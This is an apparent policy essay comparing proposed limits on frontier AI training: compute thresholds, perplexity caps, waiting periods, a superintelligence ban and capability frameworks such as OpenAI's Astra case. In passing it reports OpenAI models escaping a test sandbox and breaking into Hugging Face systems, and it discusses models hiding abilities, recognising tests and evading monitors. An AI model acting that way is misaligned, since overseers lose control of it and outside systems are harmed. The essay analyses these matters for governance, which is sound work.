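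The fastest rate probably hasn't held for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. If the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 60 in each of the next three years, anyone with 16 H100s could now train an equally capable model in under an hour, which is hard to believe. If it had fallen by a factor of 3 each year, they would need about nine months.

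Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A fixed limit that was safe could become too high within a month, with little warning.

This is why their treaty also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If the restriction worked, the erosion in the table would largely stop. But it makes the proposal much more drastic than a limit on a few huge runs, because governments would have to monitor what researchers work on. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also say that banning research is normally a bad idea.

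The other answer is to keep changing the threshold. A California state department sends the legislature recommendations about the definitions each year. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best.

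That rule would lower the threshold, but much of the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission then made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

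Both sides can fairly call 10²⁵ outdated because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. The Commission can't serve both with one number, because picking out the few most advanced models means raising the threshold as everyone trains larger ones, while marking a fixed level of danger means lowering it as smaller runs become more capable.

### Whether anyone could enforce the ban

A compute limit is easier to police than most limits on software because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities. They would use sales records, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips.

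A stricter limit is harder to enforce. A thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at full speed. At the prices in the draft, they would cost around $31 million, which many companies could afford, let alone a government. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time, and that many chips are much harder to hide.

MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It hopes that someone would notice an illegal run on so few chips, since the run would take two years. One reader of its post objected that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and inspectors couldn't prevent it. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI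 through compute would probably be infeasible.

The low threshold for cluster size also affects people whose work has nothing to do with superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary, 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns. A lab with a few more would have to move its machines into a monitored facility, even if it used them to study proteins.

The limit also wouldn't achieve much if only one country adopted it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They concede that the political will for a joint agreement doesn't yet exist.

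### What a cap would cost

How much people would lose depends on whether governments stop new training or withdraw existing models. MIRI proposes only stopping new training, so people could keep using the models they already have, and developers could make modest changes to them. Withdrawing models would take away their benefits immediately, and it wouldn't work for models whose files are public.

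A training ban mainly deprives people of the better models they would otherwise have had. Bommasani and colleagues expect that frontier AI could bring transformative benefits in medicine, agriculture, education and several other fields. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

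If the cap had always been in force, it would have stopped all of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. These include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, came out slightly too late to be counted. Anyone can download both models. By MIRI's own judgment, none of these models was dangerous in the relevant sense, so every one of them would have been a false alarm. MIRI can reasonably reply that a limit meant for the future should not be judged on past models, but the people who used those models would have had to go without them.

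Estimating the value of future models is much more speculative. Suppose each year's new models would add another $100 billion to the annual benefits of AI. A ban on new models would then lose $100 billion in its first year, $200 billion in its second, and a total of $5.5 trillion over ten years. If existing models were worth $200 billion a year, withdrawing them as well would add $2 trillion to the ten-year loss.

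Suppose that human extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people. The ten-year ban would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. If the benefits of AI were ten times larger, the ban would need to reduce the chance by 0.7 points. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk at around 10%, and if so, the ban looks worthwhile even at the higher cost.

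These estimates are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. They leave out lives that better AI might save, which the economic models of delay are meant to count, and they assume that the ban works. A ban that only moves training to secret sites would cost nearly as much and might increase the risk.

The ban could also slow the research that is supposed to allow it to be lifted. Some people who favour a slower, supervised build-up of AI argue that researchers learn most about controlling capable models by experimenting on them, and that stronger models would help with that research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early automated researchers would be trustworthy or able to solve the problem in time. Their draft lets the technical body approve safety evaluations above the limit, but a cautious body might approve very few.

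### What a compute threshold misses and what it catches

Even a perfectly enforced threshold would sort some models wrongly. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for getting frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it has already trained, or give a finished model more computing power each time it answers a question. The last method needs no extra training, and *Beyond Training* finds no existing compute threshold that covers it.

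Fine-tuning is especially hard to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Somebody could therefore add dangerous skills to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using less than 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's post-training limit would allow. The same study warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities with far less compute.

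Limits on training compute can also miss dangerous narrow models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A small model trained on virus genomes could seriously worry a biologist even if its training used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute thresholds also wrongly flag some models, mostly large ones that do ordinary things. Bommasani and colleagues point out that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, so the same threshold is strict for one kind and loose for another. Inefficient training also inflates a model's total. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek-R1 took roughly a tenth as much and falls below it. By compute alone, Llama looks more dangerous, although DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier in 2025.

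Like the Frontier Model Forum, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute at most as a first filter, which makes errors tolerable. A harmless model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP goes through unnecessary tests, and its developer loses some time and money. The EU could reduce that loss by letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk, an approach that Yoshua Bengio and other experts support. It can also correct misses by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

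A ban also has to rely on computing power as a crude measure of danger, but each false alarm prevents an entire model from being trained. No one can then find out that the model would have been harmless.

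## Limits on training set by measured ability and by waiting periods

In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed conditions under which developers could train models beyond today's frontier. OpenAI's leaders want developers to stop at an agreed level of ability until they can properly supervise what they have built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to wait two or three months before using a new model to help build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt. He argues that advanced AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely if they slow down, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

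### Measuring the model instead of the chips

A limit on a model's performance, unlike a limit in FLOP, doesn't get looser when somebody finds a better algorithm. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It uses log-perplexity, which testers calculate on text the model didn't see in training.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. A tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and records the error as −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the right token a 90% chance, the error is 0.11. If it gave the right token only a 10% chance, the error is 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average error over all N tokens in the test:

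log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score zero. A score of L means that the model gives the right token an average probability of e⁻ᴸ (using the geometric mean). The table uses this formula to convert Pachocki's approximate figures, assuming that he uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to the score |
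|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only about ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that produces new mathematics. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

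Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing a shared limit. He gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then set another limit further on.

Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year before one model suddenly began to solve many of them. He believes something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that progress in monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. So far, he attributes most of the sharp improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

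The proposal includes a measure and a consequence, but it doesn't yet include a limit or anyone to decide whether a model has crossed it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date. Reuters also pointed out that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

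### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity measures the results of pretraining, and Pachocki concedes that it doesn't account for later improvements. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite appearing almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, so anyone tracking only perplexity would have seen little of it.

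Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it is hard to predict when a limit of 0.70 would first stop anything. The trend from 2023 to 2025 suggests a long wait, but the 2026 trend suggests a short one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of text.

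Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the score can't reach zero, and a small improvement near the floor may represent a large gain in ability. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. People who agree on 0.70 as a limit may therefore disagree about how much progress it allows.

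Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads a document as 1,000 tokens with an average error of 0.8, while another reads it as 800 longer tokens with an average error of 1.0. Both have a total error of 800, so they predict the document equally well, but the second model's average error, or log-perplexity, is a quarter higher. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the total error by the size of the text in bytes instead. Microsoft didn't need to do this when it followed OpenAI's example, because its MAI-2 Base model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's and OpenAI let it use the same test. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So companies can make this comparison if they are willing to share test data.

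A better score doesn't always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model can get a better perplexity score despite being less accurate. Suppose two models choose between two words. Model A gives the right word a 60% chance nine times out of ten and a 40% chance otherwise. Model B gives it a 95% chance eight times out of ten and a 40% chance otherwise. Model A picks the right word more often, but its average log loss, the error from which perplexity is calculated, is 0.55, compared with 0.22 for model B.

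Companies could also cheat easily by changing a model's confidence. A company near a limit would want a bad score, so it could adjust the model's output to make a 90% probability appear as 50%. The model would still choose the same word, but its error on that word would rise from 0.11 to 0.69. To detect this, an inspector would need access to the model itself, not just a reported score.

Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's private codebase, which makes sense for tracking OpenAI's progress. But code is a poor test for narrow models, such as one trained on virus genomes. A shared limit would therefore need tests on several kinds of text, and even those would miss some dangerous models.

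Despite these faults, perplexity is more useful than FLOP for tracking the best general-purpose models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. Each company could at least publish how its own scores change between models. Anthropic had not published its scores when thezvi wrote, possibly because securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December, after its stock-market listing.

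### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, in a post published by OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader proposal to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

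This would deliberately stop some models even if they had no harmful aims. Altman and Brockman consider loss of control dangerous in itself, so they wouldn't necessarily see that as a false alarm. But somebody would have to decide whether to compare the model with an ordinary adult, a leading scientist or a team of scientists, which are very different standards.

The standard could also rise over time, because people with good AI tools can do more than people without them. Each new model might raise the human level that limits the next one, so companies could keep building stronger models while staying the same distance ahead of people who use AI. The baseline for marginal risk can drift in the same way. A limit based on unaided people would avoid this, but it might be too strict if AI tools do help people supervise AI.

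Perplexity isn't sufficient on its own because it compares models with each other, not with people. Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other tests. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. They chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

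A tester could test monitorability by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many a monitor catches. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of similar cases, the tester would need about 300 planted cases in a row without a miss, or about 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%. That is practical, but the planted cases may not resemble what a model would do if it were trying to hide something. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when they are in a test, which would make good results less reassuring.

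### Safety cases before training continues

Altman and Brockman would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This is usually called a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model can't get out of the computers it runs on, that it can't secretly damage the research, and that staff would notice if it tried.

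Under an ordinary capability threshold, a developer can continue unless testers find something dangerous, but a developer that needs a safety case has to stop unless it can show that continuing is safe. When evidence is missing, requiring a safety case will therefore cause more false alarms and fewer misses. That is a good trade if a miss would be catastrophic, but the requirement could stop harmless work for a long time if nobody knows how to produce the evidence.

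Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases by the time a model is first used, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, is an obvious place to require a safety case. It can add dangerous abilities that perplexity doesn't show, and a model may already be using tools while it trains. Developers can also pause such a run without losing the work, so a false alarm would usually just delay the model.

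But the value of a safety case depends on who checks it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that no rule could specify risk reports well enough to prevent a company from writing a misleading one. He accuses Anthropic of already having one document for California's SB 53 and following another. The same could happen to safety cases if regulators checked only whether a developer had submitted one, so outsiders would have to be able to reject them.

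### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's first essay, in September, said that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. His second essay turns this into five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
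- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as a company's employees.
- Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
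- The authorities can block training or deployment if a model reaches a certain level of ability without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build more capable successors without human involvement. He says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it influenced the next one.

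How much time the wait adds depends on how much better the new model is at research than the model the developer may still use. Suppose the next model needs 360 days of research at the speed of people working without AI. If the older model doubles that speed and the new one triples it, the research takes 120 days without a wait. During a 90-day wait, the older model helps complete 180 days' worth of work, and the new one then helps finish the rest in 60 days. The total is 150 days, so the 90-day wait delays the next model by only 30 days. The table shows this case and two others.

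| How much each model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model 2 times, new model 3 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| Older model 3 times, new model 30 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |
| Older model 10 times, new model 30 times | 12 days | 21 days | 36 days | 36 days |

When AI improves gradually, the wait slows the developer only a little. It slows the developer much more after a sudden jump, when people most need time to look at the new model. In the last row, though, the older model can finish the research in 36 days by itself, so an agency couldn't slow the developer any further by extending the wait.

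The wait would still limit how quickly models could help to improve their successors. If every model has to wait 90 days before helping to build another, a chain in which each model helps to build the next can grow by at most four models a year. With a 14-day wait, it can grow by at most 26. Either wait would slow recursive self-improvement but not stop it, unless the authorities also used their power to block a model.

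Checking the rule would be harder than measuring perplexity. An evaluator would need records of what each model did inside the company, and much of that work is ambiguous. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. If a new model fixes a bug in a program that prepares training data, it may have helped its successor even if nobody intended it to. Safety research often has the same effect, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

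A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger it. A rule could instead start the wait once the total improvement since the last wait passed an agreed amount. Perplexity could measure part of that improvement, but gains from reinforcement learning would need other tests.

Evaluators with full access could settle many of these doubtful cases. thezvi reports that companies have not given them all the access that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect trade secrets. Without good access, an outsider would mostly be checking the company's account of how it had used the model.

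### Anthropic's trial and its delayed training run

Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has checked that internal use is safe. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

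Fourteen days is enough to prevent a new model from going straight to work on its successor, but it leaves little time for careful study, especially if testers have to build new tests for abilities they didn't expect. The trial is more useful for finding out whether staff can tell forbidden research from permitted research, which lawmakers would need to know.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

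The number shows that Anthropic used the time, but not whether the next run will be safe, because one serious remaining fault may matter more than 18,000 small ones. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, but it hasn't published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether it should be.

Six weeks is a significant delay in a close race. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year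 earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal about three months of progress a year ago.

The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its small-scale research and could apply any better training method it found in December to the January run. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

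While one company waits, its rivals can catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Altman and Brockman complain that companies make such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for a common rule, because without one the most careful company is at a disadvantage.

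### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter limits on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that companies could be dissolved.

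How strict the permanent ban would be depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. MeriTalk quotes a stricter summary, which includes any AI that matches people across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any AI that could easily be modified to do so.

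A system could match people at many tasks without being a threat to humanity. Under the stricter wording, the ban might cover existing models, since they can already write software, translate and solve difficult mathematical problems. The wording in the press release is looser, but a regulator would still have to count domains and decide how much each one matters.

Under either definition, a developer can't know in advance whether a training run is legal, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The department would have to rely on compute, perplexity or the results of earlier models instead. Because the penalty is prison, cautious developers would stay well below the limit, so the ban would also deter training that the bill allows. The sponsors' summary also gives no fixed length for the pause. If the department took years to write its rules, the temporary part of the bill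 would become a long ban on ordinary frontier models.

Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That would go beyond Amodei's proposal, which allows a new model to help build its successor after the waiting period. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better", and repeated his call for a ban. Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

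The case for the ban depends on whether companies and regulators would recognise danger in time. If they would, Amodei's system can block the dangerous models while keeping more of the benefits of AI. If a model could hide its abilities, or become uncontrollable soon after training, the power to block it later would be of little use. The bill's sponsors don't have to predict exactly when that would happen, but they accept losing every useful superintelligent system to avoid the dangerous ones.

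thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every country. This is a useful question because only one of his three objections is about authoritarian states getting ahead. If he would still oppose a worldwide pause, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mainly about whether anyone can build such systems safely, and better verification between countries wouldn't resolve it.

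The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors presented it. A day earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". In September he also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### Regulators, incumbents and China

Other critics think even Amodei's rules are too strict. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep competitors out, as Freedom Bunker reports.

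His worry about officials applies most clearly to the power to extend the wait. An agency that could keep extending it could ban a model without proving that it was dangerous. Amodei does want the authorities to follow a clear procedure before they block a model. A law could also set a maximum extension and let developers appeal to a court, although a court might not have the expertise to judge the evidence quickly.

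The charge that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from competition is plausible but incomplete. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't face them, but a start-up that caught up with Anthropic would face all of them at once, just as it became a serious competitor. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

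Some readers saw his September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That suspicion doesn't affect whether a waiting period would work, but it is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose its length.

Critics also say that China would ignore an American speed limit and overtake the United States. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, instead described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China.

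How quickly China might catch up depends on how much the wait slows American developers. Suppose they are six months ahead, and China progresses as fast as they would have without the rule. If a 90-day wait lengthens each generation from 120 to 150 days, American progress falls to 80% of its former speed, and China catches up in 30 months. If the wait lengthens each generation from 12 to 93 days, China catches up in about seven months. The United States would therefore lose little of its lead while AI research speeds up gradually, but one country would find it difficult to keep the wait in place alone after a sudden jump in research speed. Export controls could give the United States more time by slowing Chinese developers, though China could still overtake if it found a way to speed up research with the chips it had.

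## Capability tests and the safeguards they trigger

Once a model exists, its developer no longer has to guess its abilities from computing power or perplexity. Testers can give it dangerous tasks in a controlled setting and see how well it does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that explain what they will do with the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how these usually work, and the full sequence has five steps:

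1. Analysts write a threat scenario. They may start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask how AI could help to cause it. They may also start from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them.
2. The company picks out the ability that matters most in the scenario and sets a capability threshold.
3. Testers measure the model on tasks that stand in for that ability.
4. A committee decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
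5. If it has, the company adds safeguards and decides whether they are good enough for release or further training.

The last step has its own threshold, which applies to the model and its safeguards together. A model can therefore be far above a capability threshold and still go on sale.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. The thresholds in the three areas are, in simplified form:

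| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets when given only a goal |
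| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. A High rating in AI research requires only tighter security. A Critical rating in any of the three areas requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

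Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The word "significantly" in its earlier policy was as vague as OpenAI's "meaningful", so the two companies could reach different conclusions from identical test results.

OpenAI, however, uses a fixed baseline. It compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't loosen when a rival releases something better. But OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

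### From a score to a verdict

Nobody can ethically measure "meaningful help" by asking novices to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. It therefore asks models to troubleshoot experiments. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level in question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results for High in biology:

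| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on failed virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on know-how that people learn by doing | 80% | 63.3% | 90% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

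The last column is there because Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions. In the third test, it refused or avoided about 16 of the 60. Its raw score is below the threshold, so testers who looked only at that score would have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper limit of 90%. Its true score may not be much lower, because Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions (86%) right.

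The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, and can order deeper studies. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can reject. Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily".

These thresholds come from experts' scores, although High is about novices. On the virology test, a virologist at the 80th percentile scored roughly 31%. Astra is clearly better than most specialists at answering written questions about failed experiments, but that doesn't show that a beginner with Astra could make an experiment work.

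The four tests for Critical in biology are less settled. In one, a model has to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals. Astra's best score on that test was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, and it scored below the threshold on the other three as well. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and admits they were difficult to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

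### When a company can't rule out danger

If a capability test gives ambiguous results, a company can wait for proof that the model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or it can add them unless it can rule danger out, as several companies did in 2025.

"Rule out" can only mean "make unlikely", because no test reduces the probability to zero. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and their tests would flag 80% of models that had crossed it and 10% of models that hadn't. If the tests don't flag this model, the chance falls to about 5%. If the tests would flag only half of the models that had crossed the threshold, the same result lowers the chance to only about 12%.

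If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a company following the cost rule adds safeguards when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds about 9%. The same clean test result is enough to clear the model if the tests are good but not if they are poor. This gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since better ones will reduce false alarms.

OpenAI had earlier applied this kind of caution at the High level. In June 2025, as its models approached that threshold in biology, it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The first general-purpose model with protections for that level followed in March, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it. In each case, OpenAI could add safeguards and carry on.

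On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of promising results in coding and hacking tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, the level at which the written response is to halt. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and let other work on the model continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

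These precautions used computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, though the break-in at Hugging Face was part of the reason.

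### The evidence for Astra's designation

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach Critical. The company released the model two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score was weaker evidence than it looked, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had seen in training. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

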